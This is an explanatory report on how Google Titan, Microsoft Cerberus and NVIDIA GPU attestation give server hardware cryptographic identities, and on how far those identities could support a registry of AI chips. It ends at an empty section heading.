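# Cloud operators' own hardware roots of trust (Google Titan, Microsoft Cerberus, AWS Nitro) and the tracking of AI chips

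## How hardware proves its identity, and what tracking AI chips requires

Google, Microsoft and Amazon design their own security hardware and build it into the servers in their data centres. Google's is called Titan, Microsoft's is called Cerberus, and Amazon's belongs to a family of parts called Nitro. Among other things, this hardware gives a server or circuit board an identity that the company can check electronically. The company itself vouches for that identity.

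The AI chips in those servers often come from another company, and many of them now have identities too. A graphics processor (GPU) from NVIDIA, the largest seller of AI chips, holds a secret key that NVIDIA has vouched for. The server around it may hold another secret key, vouched for by the operator, which is the company that runs the data centre and rents out the computing. A government that wants a record of which AI chips exist and who has them would have to decide whether to rely on the chipmaker's word about the GPU, the operator's word about the server, or both.

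People want a record of AI chips mainly because the United States restricts exports of advanced ones, and because a future treaty on AI might limit how many each party may own. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a registry in which owners report their chips and the chips' locations to a central regulator, and every sale requires an update. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes starting earlier, by registering chips when they are made, and also logging their declared uses and border crossings. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) extends the record to the chip's destruction and compares it to the accounting that states do for nuclear material. All of these schemes need a way to check that a physical chip is the one listed in the record.

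Checking serial numbers is the obvious way to track AI chips, but serial-number stickers can be moved to other hardware. US prosecutors allege that defendants smuggling Supermicro servers into China filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers after the real ones had left, Fortune (2026) reported in March. Prosecutors say cameras filmed two people using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the dummies, which later fooled a US Department of Commerce audit. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) suggest using serial numbers as a first screen, then confirming a chip's identity with a cryptographic test while it is powered on.

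### Keys, certificates and chains

The cryptographic test uses a key pair, two large numbers that a device or its maker generates together. The private key stays secret inside the device, while the public key can be shared with anyone. The device can sign a message with the private key, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature came from the matching private key without learning the private key itself. A checker can therefore send a random number, get it back signed, and conclude that the responder has the right private key. A serial number provides no such proof. *Overview of TCG Technologies for Device Identification and Attestation* (2024), from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body that writes standards for this kind of hardware, points out that an identifier in ordinary flash memory is just a number, and an attacker with an exact copy can pass for the original.

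A public key alone doesn't show which device it belongs to. A certificate is a short document, signed by a certificate authority, that ties a public key to a particular device. The usual standard for hardware is IEEE 802.1AR, and the Trusted Computing Group likens its certificates to a cryptographic version of a product's serial number plate. They usually contain the model, serial number and public key, and the manufacturer usually signs them.

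The manufacturer usually signs a device's identity, but the standard allows for another signer. The manufacturer installs an initial identity before shipping, and the owner may later add a local one, which names the device in the owner's own scheme, much like an asset tag. The dispute over AI chips is largely about which of these signatures to believe, and for what. A chipmaker certificate traces back to the company that designed the chip, and an operator certificate to the company that runs the data centre. Sometimes these are the same company, since Google and Amazon also design accelerators (chips built for AI computation, including GPUs). The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) treats keeping the two separate as a protection, because a dishonest operator would then need the vendor's collusion.

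A device's certificate leads back to an authority through a chain of signatures. The authority normally keeps its most important key, the root key, locked away and uses it only to sign certificates for a few subordinate authorities, which in turn sign certificates for devices. The verifier, which is whoever does the checking, starts with the device's certificate and confirms each signature using the public key in the certificate above it. The root certificate at the top is signed with its own key, so it proves nothing by itself, and the verifier must already have a genuine copy. OPC Foundation's *Device Identity*, part of a standard for industrial equipment, requires the verifier to obtain the authority's certificate through a separate channel that authenticates where it came from.

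A certificate can also become untrustworthy after the authority signs it. A thief may extract the private key, or the authority may discover that it certified the wrong device. The authority can then revoke the certificate, declaring that nobody should rely on it any more, but this only protects verifiers who check for revocation. NVIDIA's *API Documentation* describes a live service that verifiers can query to check whether NVIDIA's device identity certificates have been revoked.

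### Measurement, attestation and DICE

A valid signature identifies the device, but a genuine device can run malicious firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls it. Measurement addresses this by having each piece of code compute a hash of the next piece before running it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code. Nothing measures the first piece, called the root of trust, so everyone has to assume it behaves correctly. Designers keep it small and usually put it in memory that nobody can rewrite.

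Attestation links a device's identity to its measurements. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number used only once, and the device returns the nonce and its measurements under a signature. The nonce prevents a compromised device from replaying an old, clean report. The verifier then checks the certificate chain, checks for revocation, and compares the measurements with the values the firmware's publisher says to expect. Someone still has to act on the result. The Trusted Computing Group notes that a verifier that only files attestations where nobody checks them does nothing for security, and the same is true of a chip registry.

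DICE, the Device Identifier Composition Engine, is a standard way to get identity and measurement together out of very little hardware. The maker gives each chip its own random secret, typically 256 bits long. At power-on the chip's first code reads that secret, measures the next layer of firmware, and computes

new secret = hash(chip secret, hash(next firmware)).

A hardware latch then hides the chip secret while the machine runs. The firmware gets only the new secret, from which it cannot work out the chip secret, and each later layer repeats the step with the secret it received. The maker certifies a device key at the factory, and this key stays the same. A second, derived key depends on both the chip and the firmware, so it changes if the firmware is altered. At each start, the device key signs a new certificate for the derived key, so the verifier can use a single certificate chain to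 identify the chip and what it loaded.

Parts inside a server commonly exchange certificates and signed measurements over a protocol called SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), which gives each device several numbered slots for certificate chains. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes how the ConnectX-9 network card uses these slots. Slot 0 holds the chain for the card's built-in identity, and customers may load their own chains into other slots, so at least on a network card, the maker's signature and the customer's can coexist on one chip.

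### Whose identity a server has

A hardware identity belongs to a particular part of a server rather than to the server as a whole, so it is useful to ask which part is being identified. A server contains many small computers besides its main processor, including disk controllers, network cards and accelerators, often from different suppliers and each with its own root of trust. Even a box from a single supplier can hold several roots of trust. NVIDIA's documentation for the GB200 switch system, which connects GPUs within a rack, describes several attesting parts, each with a separate key and a separate chain up to an NVIDIA authority.

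Titan, Cerberus and Nitro all sit beside and guard two parts of a server, the boot flash and the baseboard management controller (BMC). Boot flash is the memory chip that stores the first firmware the main processor loads. The BMC is a small separate computer on the motherboard that lets staff restart, update or reinstall the server remotely, even when the main processor is not working. An attacker who controls either part controls the machine at a level below the operating system, which may never detect it. Guarding these parts suits a company that wants to know its servers started with untampered firmware. It also means that the operator primarily gets a machine identity, which belongs to a server or board and not to any accelerator plugged into it.

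### The certificate chain in an NVIDIA GPU

NVIDIA has published little about how its GPUs' security works internally. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced it together on an H100, a data-centre GPU, partly by intercepting functions in NVIDIA's driver and attestation software. They found a chain of five certificates, which from top to bottom are NVIDIA's root certificate, a model certificate, a provisioner certificate, a device identity certificate for the individual GPU, and an attestation certificate.

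The last two distinguish one GPU from another. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a device identity key into fuses on the silicon, and NVIDIA's provisioner authority signs that key's certificate. When the GPU starts, it combines its fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive an attestation key, much as in DICE. The device identity key then signs the attestation key's certificate.

The verifier reads the device identity and attestation certificates from the GPU and gets the other three from the driver. It replaces the driver's copy of the root certificate with its own, because a compromised driver could supply a false one. It then checks the certificates with NVIDIA's revocation service. If everything passes, the verifier requests the attestation report and compares its 64 measurement records with reference values that NVIDIA signs and publishes.

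Intel's attestation service covers NVIDIA GPUs as well as Intel's own processors. Intel (2026) publishes a sample result showing similar checks for two GPUs from NVIDIA's newer Blackwell generation. Each GPU has its own 48-digit identifier, a matching nonce, a revocation status of "good" and a certificate that expires on 31 December 9999.

A result like that shows that NVIDIA certified a GPU with this key, that something with access to the key answered just now, and that the GPU started with firmware NVIDIA recognises. It doesn't show who owns the GPU, who is renting it, which server it is in or what it is computing. It is also reliable only if nobody has extracted the key from the chip. NVIDIA's threat model excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the package to probe the connections inside. Gu and colleagues consider these attacks difficult and very likely to ruin the chip,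 which makes thieves less of a concern than a government with many GPUs to spare.

Identity alone also doesn't show where a chip is, because the same GPU produces equally valid signatures in Singapore and in Shenzhen. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) makes this point about NVIDIA's attestation. Locating a chip requires a separate test, such as timing its replies to servers at known places.

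### Five tests for an identity

A cloud customer attests a rented GPU to check whether it is safe to use now, but a registry has to track the same chip for years, through several owners, some of whom may lie. Tracking it this way requires an identity with five properties.

1. It belongs to one chip. Registries and export licences count chips, and a server may hold several; the machine that Gu and colleagues tested had eight H100s. An identity that belongs only to the motherboard could remain perfectly valid after someone had removed all eight.

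2. Nobody can copy it. Stickers and stored numbers fail here. A private key that never leaves the silicon does far better, subject to the physical attacks above and to the honesty of whoever handled the key at the factory.

3. An outsider can check it. The outsider might be a regulator, an auditor, a buyer or the other party to a treaty. Such a person needs a genuine root certificate, a way to get a nonce to the chip and an answer back, and current information on revocation and firmware. NVIDIA describes its certificate service as publicly accessible, which covers part of this. Still, Intel's service either forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA for a verdict or does the check locally with reference values and revocation answers that come from NVIDIA. Operators hold information of another kind, such as whether a device turned up in the data centre where they expected it, and the Trusted Computing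 Group concedes that customers have little view of that.

4. It survives repair and sale. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 NVIDIA GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, where staff physically replaced about 0.45% a year, or roughly nine in every 2,000. Chips may also pass through server builders, distributors and resellers before anybody switches them on in a data centre. The identity has to stay with the chip through all of this and still mean something to the next holder, who may have no dealings with the last one.

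5. Its issuer can withdraw it. The expiry date in the year 9999 is no quirk of Intel's sample: the OPC Foundation notes that 802.1AR recommends exactly that date for device certificates. It suits equipment that may run for decades, but it means the certificate will never lapse by itself, and revocation has to do all the work. The authority's own certificate may expire sooner, and after that nobody can fully verify the device certificates beneath it.

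One view is that the identities issued by the operators' systems complement the certificates chipmakers put in their chips, and that a record of AI chips should use both. The other is that having several signing authorities fragments the record of which chip is which, and that tracking should use only the chipmaker's certificate.

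## Google Titan: identities recorded when the security chip is made

Google began shipping devices with dedicated roots of trust in 2009, using chips it bought from other companies. The suppliers gave it little or no access to their source code, so it couldn't fully check what the chips did. By 2014 Google had concluded that it needed to design its own, according to its *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025). The result was Titan, a small, low-power processor with its own memory, random number generator and cryptographic circuits. Google puts it in servers, network equipment and other data-centre hardware.

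Google has given similar names to other products. Titan M is a security chip in Pixel phones, and Titan Security Keys are small devices for signing in to online accounts. Neither identifies servers. Titanium is Google's name for the whole set of security hardware in its data centres, including Titan.

Most public information about Titan comes from Google. Its most detailed documents on Titan date from 2024 and early 2025, so current practice may differ.

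### How a new chip gets its identity

Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip*, last updated in January 2025, describes how Google gives each Titan chip an identity before it leaves the plant where an outside contractor packages and tests the finished silicon. This happens in a secure room with a camera in every corner and a door used only for operational emergencies. Nobody is in the room during the process. Chips enter through an enclosure in one wall, and an automated handler presses each one onto a bed of contact pins, which power it on.

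Each handler has a Titan chip of its own, called the Scribe, which runs the process. Epoxy covers the Scribe, with unique markings that would show any tampering. Each new chip goes through five steps:

1. The Scribe sends the new chip some provisioning firmware. The chip checks the firmware's signature using a public key in its permanent memory.
2. The firmware uses the chip's random number generator to create a secret and burns it into the chip's fuses. Every key the chip derives from then on comes from this secret.
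3. The chip derives a key pair and puts the public key in a short document called a personalization manifest. It authenticates the manifest with a class key, which is part of the chip's circuit design.
4. The Scribe reads the manifest and signs it with a key that only this Scribe has.
5. The signed manifest goes into a registry database at Google.

The new chip generates the secret internally and sends out only the public key, so the secret never reaches the Scribe. Someone at the packaging plant who tampered with a Scribe would still have no secret to copy into a second chip. In *Hot Chips 2018*, a live blog of a talk by Google's engineers at a chip conference, Cutress (2018) recorded them saying that the chip generates its keys automatically and the manufacturer can't interfere.

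*Titan in depth* (Savagaonkar and Porter, 2017) says that the manufacturing process generates unique keying material for each chip and stores it in the registry, which could mean that Google kept copies of the secrets. In the 2025 description, only the public key leaves the chip. The arrangement protects Google from its contractor, but an outsider would still have to trust Google because it controls the firmware that creates the secret.

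A thief with a working Scribe could also sign manifests for counterfeit chips. Google therefore keeps the Scribe's signing key only in volatile memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off, so a Scribe that has been unplugged and stolen no longer holds its key. Each time a Scribe powers on, it has to fetch an encrypted copy of its key from a Google service, and no other Scribe can decrypt that copy. Google creates the copy when it first registers the Scribe, at an in-person ceremony that needs a quorum of authorised people (any three out of five, for example).

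Google also restricts the chip after recording its identity. According to Cutress's notes, the chip has six life-cycle stages and records them by blowing fuses, so it can never return to an earlier stage. Ordinary firmware replaces the provisioning firmware, and the chip can no longer export its identity data after manufacturing.

When Google adds a server to its production network, its back-end systems look up the Titan chip's public key in the collection of manifests. If the key is there, the chip came through the sealed room. Savagaonkar and Porter also describe an offline certificate authority from which a Titan chip can request a certificate. Under the direction of a quorum of administrators, the authority checks the request against the registry, which serves Google's own systems, before issuing the certificate.

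Google already does for its security chips much of what *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes for AI chips. It records each Titan chip at manufacture, under a key that the chip can later prove it holds. The registry shows that this is practical on a production line. But it lists only Titan chips, so Google could use it to count AI chips only by also recording which accelerators each Titan chip is installed alongside.

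### Starting the server

A Titan chip sits between a processor and the flash memory that holds the processor's boot firmware. The processor may be the main CPU, the BMC or an accelerator. Titan communicates with it over SPI, a simple serial connection, and can read every byte of boot firmware before the processor runs it. The server then starts in this order:

1. Titan holds the CPU in reset and runs code from its own read-only memory.
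2. It tests its memory for signs of tampering.
3. The read-only code checks the signature on Titan's firmware, mixes that firmware's identity into the keys the chip will derive, and loads the firmware.
4. Titan's firmware checks the signature on the server's boot firmware. The processor can't read the flash until this check succeeds.
5. Titan releases the processor from reset, and the server boots.
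6. The boot firmware may load further software, measure it, and send the measurements to Titan.

Google calls the result first-instruction integrity, meaning it can identify the software the machine ran from the first instruction. Titan checks signatures again whenever someone updates the boot firmware, which makes it hard for an intruder to leave a backdoor that survives a restart.

Titan can also help protect the record of a machine's history. Savagaonkar and Porter explain that the chip can sign each entry in an audit log together with the next value of a counter that only goes up. If someone deletes or changes an entry, checking the signatures and counter values will reveal it, even if that person has full control of the server's operating system. Google describes the feature as a defence against its own insiders, but a registry inspector would want much the same protection for a log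 of repairs and part swaps.

Titan is a separate chip on the board, so its weak point is the wiring. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google*, last updated in September 2024, acknowledges that an attacker can bypass an external root of trust by tampering with the SPI connection. To address this, Google also uses Caliptra, an open-source root of trust inside the processor's own package, which chip designers can build into CPUs, GPUs and Google's own accelerators (TPUs). For tracking AI chips, Caliptra's location matters more than its resistance to tampering, because an identity inside the accelerator's package moves with the accelerator, while Titan's stays on the board.

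### Sealing a credential to approved software

Google's servers identify themselves to each other with a machine credential, which consists of a key pair and a certificate from Google's internal certificate authority. Each server checks the other's certificate before they exchange traffic. Google Cloud's paper on boot integrity, last updated in May 2024, explains how Google seals this credential so that only a machine that has started with approved software can use it. To seal it, Google encrypts the credential and attaches a policy that the machine must satisfy before Titan will decrypt it.

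Suppose researchers find a flaw in version A of the kernel, the core of the operating system, and Google wants to move a server to version B. Google's automation system sends the intended version to the system that issues credentials. The credential system sends the server's Titan chip a request for a sealing key that works only if the machine boots version B, and checks that the key it receives has that condition. It then issues a new machine credential, encrypts it with the sealing key and stores it on the server's disk.

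The next time the server starts, each layer of software measures the layer above it before handing over control. The operating system gets the new credential only if all the measurements match the policy. Google also revokes the old credential, so a server still running version A can't decrypt the new credential or use the old one. It can't join its cluster or receive jobs until someone, or more likely Google's repair software, updates it.

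If a machine can use its credential, that is evidence that it started with the intended software, so other servers don't need to examine the measurements themselves. Google calls this implicit attestation. Stealing the encrypted file doesn't help an attacker, because only the Titan chip that supplied the sealing key can open it.

The machine credential is a poor basis for a long-term registry, however, because Google replaces it when the approved software changes. That could happen many times while the server stays in the same rack. A record meant to track a server for years would have to use the lasting identity, which is the key that Titan derives from its fused secret.

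### Locking out old Titan firmware

Titan's own firmware can have flaws too, and an attacker could reinstall a flawed version after Google has fixed it, because Google's signature on the old version remains valid. Google therefore ties keys to firmware versions. Each signed release includes a security version number, which Google raises when it fixes a vulnerability. At start-up, Titan's bootloader passes this number to the hardware that derives keys. Firmware with version number X can get the keys for X and all earlier versions, but not for later ones.

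Suppose a Titan chip runs version 4, and its server's machine credential is sealed with key 4. Researchers find a serious flaw in version 4. Google releases version 5, then issues a new credential sealed with key 5.

| Titan firmware | Keys it can get | Old credential, sealed with key 4 | New credential, sealed with key 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 4 (flawed) | Up to 4 | Can open | Cannot open |
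| Version 5 (fixed) | Up to 5 | Can open | Can open |

The updated chip can still open everything sealed under version 4, so the server loses no data in the upgrade. If an attacker reinstalls version 4, the chip can no longer get key 5, so it can't open the new credential. The attacker could still open the old credential, but that credential is useless once Google has revoked it. When a server uses its new credential, Google can therefore conclude that the server's Titan chip started with version 5 or later.

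One way to build keys like these is a chain of one-way hashes, in which

key 4 = hash(key 5).

Firmware with key 5 can compute key 4 in one step, but firmware with key 4 can't work backwards to key 5.

Titan's signatures also include the firmware version, so a chip running version 4 can't claim to be running version 5. A verifier can then reject the old firmware without removing the chip from the registry. This only helps with flaws in firmware that Google can replace. The first code Titan runs is in read-only memory, so a serious flaw there would last as long as the chip.

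### Machines with several roots of trust

A server may contain several Titan chips. Google's *Titan-BPN Cryptographic Module FIPS 140-3 Non-Proprietary Security Policy* (March 2026) describes one that sits on a network card and checks the signature on the card's firmware. This chip has its own attestation key, which it binds to the firmware release it is running.

The document explains how the chip meets FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for cryptographic modules. It lists the chip at Level 1, the lowest of four levels. The approved services include signature checks, hashing and random number generation. The services that generate and use the attestation key, which matter for identity, are on the non-approved list, so meeting the standard gives little assurance about them.

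Other companies' components may add further roots of trust, each covering part of the machine. Google Cloud's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines*, last updated in May 2024, explains how Google checks them together. Google creates a signed policy for each machine. For every root of trust that measures and reports on firmware, the policy lists:

- the root certificate that its signatures should trace back to
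- its unique hardware identity
- the firmware it should be running, and the measurements it should report for each stage of starting up
- its name and its physical position in the machine.

Google's management software generates the policy from two records, one of the hardware that should be in the machine and one of the software that should be on it. It updates the hardware record when staff swap a part or upgrade the machine. Each machine stores its own signed policy, so a verifier doesn't need to query a central database. Each policy also has a unique serial number for revocation, which stops anyone from passing off an old policy as the current one.

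Before Google's job scheduler gives a machine any work, it fetches the policy and checks that it is genuine and current. It then sends a nonce to each root of trust and collects the signed replies. The BMC may carry these messages, but it can't forge the replies because it doesn't have the signing keys. The scheduler compares the replies, including the hardware identities, with the policy, so even a genuine replacement part would fail the check until Google updated the policy to include it.

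A machine that passes gets short-lived credentials for its job. If a machine fails, it gets no customer work and Google's repair system tries to reinstall its software. Google Cloud says most failures come from bugs in software updates, although some may be malicious. A regulator using similar checks should expect the same, and would need a way to investigate failures before treating them as smuggling.

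Google recommends that the certificate chain for each root of trust lead back to its manufacturer, with a permanent device key and a firmware-dependent key, as in DICE. If the firmware has a serious flaw, the device can load a fixed version and get a new firmware-dependent key, and verifiers can still recognise it as the same device.

This recommendation bears directly on the dispute over who should sign for AI chips. In Google's design, the manufacturer vouches for the component, while Google confirms where it belongs. For a GPU, a policy entry would contain NVIDIA's root certificate, the GPU's identity, its expected firmware and its slot in a particular server. The entry would be useful to a registry because it would connect NVIDIA's certificate to a machine that Google manages, and Google would have its own reasons to keep the entry up to date.

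But Google Cloud's example includes only a main CPU and a network card, so it doesn't establish that every GPU or TPU in Google's data centres has an entry. Google also writes the policy that states what should be in the machine. The attestation check confirms that the listed parts are present, but it can't reveal an accelerator that Google left off the list.

### What Google discloses about TPU and GPU servers

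Google Cloud says that Titan may be paired with a machine learning accelerator. Titan would then check the accelerator's boot firmware just as it checks a CPU's. According to Cutress, when Google's engineers were asked at the 2018 talk whether Titan was on a network card, they said it could go on many kinds of device and was linked to whichever one it was on. An accelerator board with its own Titan chip would therefore have an identity separate from the server's, but that identity would belong to the Titan chip, not the accelerator.

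Google has since disclosed somewhat more about TPUs. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (November 2025) describes a service that runs Gemini models on private data from people's phones. It says Google extended its Titanium security hardware to TPUs starting with the sixth generation, Trillium. The servers attest to their software, from the first replaceable code up to the operating system, using keys that Google installed at the factory and bound to Titan. Google's internal systems check this attestation, and a server that passes receives a secret key that lets phones confirm they have reached an approved server.

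Google hired the security firm NCC Group to review the service. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, describe a central Google system, Borg Prime, that checks each server's attestation and gives it a signed token. The servers then accept each other's tokens instead of checking the hardware evidence themselves. Anderson and colleagues conclude that users get strong protection from a rogue employee but must ultimately trust Google, which designs and builds the TPU hardware and runs Borg Prime.

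For a registry, it matters most whether each TPU has its own key. Google's description of keys "bound to Titan" could mean either one key per TPU or one key for a board with several TPUs. Caliptra could give each TPU an identity. Google Cloud's September 2024 document lists TPUs among the kinds of chip Caliptra protects, but doesn't specify which generations have it.

The question matters more for newer TPUs because some will leave Google's buildings. In November, Vahdat (2026) wrote in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* that Google has nearly 100 TPU customers and now lets customers install TPUs in their own data centres. The 8tx is a system for confidential computing, which protects data even while a chip is processing it. TechRadar reported the same month, in *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips, to secure*, that the 8tx uses AMD processors to check each accelerator's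 identity and security settings before letting it use protected memory.

That suggests each accelerator in an 8tx has a separate identity that other hardware can check, though TechRadar noted that key security details remain unpublished. Google could sign for a TPU both as its designer and as the operator of the server around it. The difference between these roles hardly matters inside Google's own data centres, but a TPU in a customer's building needs an identity that still works when Google doesn't run the server.

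For NVIDIA GPUs, Google relies on NVIDIA's own attestation. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation*, a guide for customers who rent protected virtual machines, tells them to make sure they have NVIDIA's official driver, which sets up an SPDM session they can use to check the GPU. The guide also warns that attestation may fail because one of the GPU's measurements doesn't match, a known problem that Google and NVIDIA are working to fix. Customers can get around it by stopping the virtual machine completely and starting it again, but an ordinary reboot doesn't help.

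Apple now uses servers containing both Google and NVIDIA hardware for its AI features. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, June 2026) describes how Google Cloud runs part of Apple's Private Cloud Compute. Titan protects the server's startup process, while Intel and NVIDIA features protect data on the CPU and on Blackwell GPUs.

Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, also from June, says that the company keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in this fleet, so that nobody can quietly rewrite earlier entries. For components that could leak user data if compromised, Apple bases software attestation on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. Apple's aim is to protect its users' data, and its contract gives it influence over Google. Still, its system is a working example of an outside company keeping its own hardware record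 and using more than one vendor's root of trust.

### OpenTitan in Google's data centres

Google also helped to start OpenTitan, an open-source design for a root-of-trust chip. Anyone can inspect the design, and a company can buy the finished chip or have its own made. The chip can hold one identity from its creator and another from its owner. If Google used OpenTitan in its data centres, outsiders could study the circuits behind a server's identity, but they would still need evidence that a particular chip matched the published design.

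In February 2025, Google announced that the chipmaker Nuvoton had begun making the first production OpenTitan chips. Google expected them in Chromebooks later that year and in data centres shortly afterwards, but this took longer than planned. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (4 March 2026) said that Chromebooks with the chip were on sale, and that deployment in Google's data centres was under way and should be complete later in 2026. In June, OpenTitan's timeline listed the Chromebooks as the first production deployment and had no entry for data centres.

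Google's posts establish that deployment of OpenTitan in its data centres had started by March 2026, but not that it was finished or how many servers had the new chip. Two of Google's other documents could give the impression of earlier or wider deployment. The September 2024 document on Titanium lists OpenTitan as a project used in Titan chips, but Nuvoton hadn't yet started making the production chip. Google may have meant that the projects share parts of their designs. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla wrote in June 2026 that Titan was deployed across Google's fleet, but they were referring to a family of chips that goes back to 2014.

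Google is working on a second OpenTitan chip. The first can check boot firmware using signatures designed to withstand quantum computers, which could eventually break the signature methods that most hardware uses today. The second is due to add newer quantum-resistant methods for both booting and attestation. Quantum-resistant attestation matters for any registry that expects to rely on a chip's signature for decades.

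## Microsoft Cerberus: a platform chip that questions other components

In November 2017 Microsoft announced Project Cerberus, its own server security chip, and gave a first draft of the specification to the Open Compute Project (OCP), a community that Facebook started in 2011 to share designs for data-centre hardware. Cerberus is a microcontroller that sits, like Titan, on the SPI connection between a processor and its boot flash. It checks the firmware before the processor starts and continues to monitor access to the flash while the server runs.

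Microsoft designed Cerberus to meet SP 800-193, a guideline from NIST, the US standards agency. Under the guideline, a server should protect its firmware from attack, detect any corruption, and recover from it. The guideline doesn't require anyone to track hardware. Cerberus needs an identity mainly so that whoever reads its measurements can tell which chip they came from.

According to Microsoft's Azure documentation, every Cerberus chip has a unique identity, with a certificate chain that ends at a Microsoft certificate authority. The chip's measurements go to Microsoft's Host Attestation Service, which determines whether the server may join Azure and run customers' work. Microsoft therefore both certifies the chip's identity and checks its measurements.

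### Platform and component roots of trust

Network cards, disks and accelerators run their own firmware, which a chip guarding the motherboard's flash can't read directly. The published design therefore uses a platform root of trust to guard the motherboard's firmware and a component root of trust in each of the other parts to check that part's firmware. The platform root of trust then challenges each component by requesting signed evidence of what it is running. According to the Open Compute Project's *OCP Security Announces version 1.0 specs for Root of Trust* (2020), the platform counts as secure only after every device has attested.

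Either kind can be a separate chip or a block inside a larger one. A security document from the Open Compute Project gives Titan and Cerberus as examples of separate chips. The *Project Cerberus* chapter of an online guide to boot security compares Cerberus with Boot Guard, Intel's system for checking firmware from inside the processor. Boot Guard checks only the main processor's firmware, while Cerberus also covers the BMC. But according to the guide, Boot Guard resists attacks on the board's wiring, which is the weak point of a separate chip like Cerberus or Titan.

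Weimer and Hamdy (2021), in *Project Cerberus*, Microsoft's draft specification for attestation, describe how these devices store measurements. Each device has up to five registers. Software can't overwrite a register with a value of its choice. It can only add to it, using

new value = hash(old value, new measurement).

The final value therefore depends on every measurement and their order. Register 0 is required and covers the device's own firmware, the keys it uses to check that firmware, and the counters that block old versions. In a platform root of trust, registers 1 and 2 cover its configuration and the results of its checks on other components. A remote verifier can use these to learn from one chip whether the rest of the server passed those checks.

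### How Cerberus checks a component

The Cerberus chip first has to find the components. It gets a list of addresses from the device that relays messages inside the server, usually the BMC. It then requests vendor and model numbers from each address and matches them to a configuration file. For a network card, the check would continue as follows:

1. The Cerberus chip requests a hash of each certificate in the card's chain. If the hashes match a chain it has already checked, it can skip the download.
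2. Otherwise, it requests the certificates themselves.
3. It confirms that it trusts the root certificate for this type of component, then checks the signatures down the chain. If this fails, it treats the card as untrusted and stops.
4. It requests the card's firmware version and finds the matching entry in a manifest, a signed file of approved values.
5. It sends a challenge containing a nonce.
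6. The card returns the value of register 0, signed with a key that only this card has.
7. The Cerberus chip checks the signature and compares the value with the manifest.

The manifest may require more than register 0. The Cerberus chip can request other registers, or the raw data behind a single measurement, such as a configuration setting. In later revisions of the draft, separate measurements must all match the same approved firmware version, so a card can't pass with a mix of old and new firmware.

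The operator chooses what happens if a component fails its check. Under a passive policy, the Cerberus chip records the failure and lets the component start. Under an active policy, it prevents the component from starting, which requires a power controller that can cut power to that component. The configuration file can also set how long to wait before checking a component again, whether it passed or failed.

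A remote service can also use the Cerberus chip to seal a secret, much as Google uses Titan to seal a machine credential. The service checks the chip's certificates and decides what its registers should contain. It then creates a random seed and derives two keys from it:

encryption key = KDF(seed, "encryption key")

signing key = KDF(seed, "signing key")

KDF is a key derivation function, a one-way calculation that produces different keys for different labels. The service encrypts the secret with the first key and uses the second to authenticate the encrypted secret together with the list of expected register values. It sends all this to the server, along with the seed in a form that only that Cerberus chip can recover.

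The Cerberus chip derives the same two keys. If the package is authentic and the registers match the list, the chip releases the encryption key, and the server can decrypt the secret. Successful decryption shows which Cerberus chip the server can reach and what that chip measured. But the chip would release the same key to anyone who sent the package again, so Weimer and Hamdy say that both the key and the secret must be used only once.

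### Component types and individual devices

Cerberus uses three kinds of manifest:

| Manifest | What it lists | What an entry identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Platform Firmware Manifest | Approved firmware versions for one processor's flash, with the expected hashes | A firmware version |
| Component Firmware Manifest | Approved measurements, trusted root certificates and the protocol to use | A type of component |
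| Platform Configuration Data | The components to check, how to reach them and what to do if they fail | A component, or a group of identical ones, by type |

None of these entries identifies an individual device. If a server had eight identical accelerators that all supported the protocol, the configuration file could describe them in one entry with a count of eight, and the component manifest would need only one set of approved values. If a technician replaced one accelerator with another of the same model, running approved firmware, the replacement would pass. The same swap would fail under Google's machine policies, which list individual devices.

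The manifests also identify servers only by type, using a platform ID, so an operator could use the same files on thousands of identical machines. This simplifies maintenance because staff can replace a broken card without needing a new manifest. A server that passes its Cerberus checks has the right kinds of parts, but a registry can't assume they are the same parts as last month.

The exchange reveals which device is present, because every component signs with a unique key and sends the certificates for it. An operator could build a history of which component was in which server by saving those certificates with the date and the identity of the Cerberus chip that received them. The record would have to include the component's permanent identity certificate, since under DICE the attestation key changes with the firmware.

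Weimer and Hamdy's draft suggests storing certificate hashes, which lets the Cerberus chip detect whether a component's certificates have changed. This is close to keeping an inventory, but the draft presents it as a way to avoid repeating work. Microsoft's documentation describes Cerberus as a check on firmware and doesn't mention using it for an inventory.

### Who signs for a component

The component manifest can list the root certificates that the Cerberus chip should trust for each type of component. If it lists none, the component's certificate chain must lead to the same root as the Cerberus chip's own. In Azure that root is Microsoft's, so the component too would need a certificate from Microsoft's authority.

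An operator can therefore either put its own certificate on each component or add the component maker's root to the manifest and rely on the maker's certificate. A component that uses Cerberus's own protocol can carry both certificates, because it can hold up to eight certificate chains and the manifest specifies which one to check.

Some hardware allows only the second option. According to NVIDIA's documentation for its networking products, their external roots of trust come with certificates that lead back to NVIDIA, and NVIDIA doesn't support alternatives. An operator that wanted Cerberus to check one of these products would have to trust NVIDIA's root.

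In a February 2022 revision, Weimer added support for components that use SPDM instead of Cerberus's own protocol. NVIDIA's GPUs also use SPDM, so a Cerberus chip could in principle check a GPU against NVIDIA's root certificate if the server's wiring let the two exchange messages. That would combine the operator's identity for the machine with the chipmaker's identity for the GPU, as recommended under the complementary view. The specification permits this arrangement, but that doesn't show that Microsoft uses it.

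### An open design with a Microsoft signature

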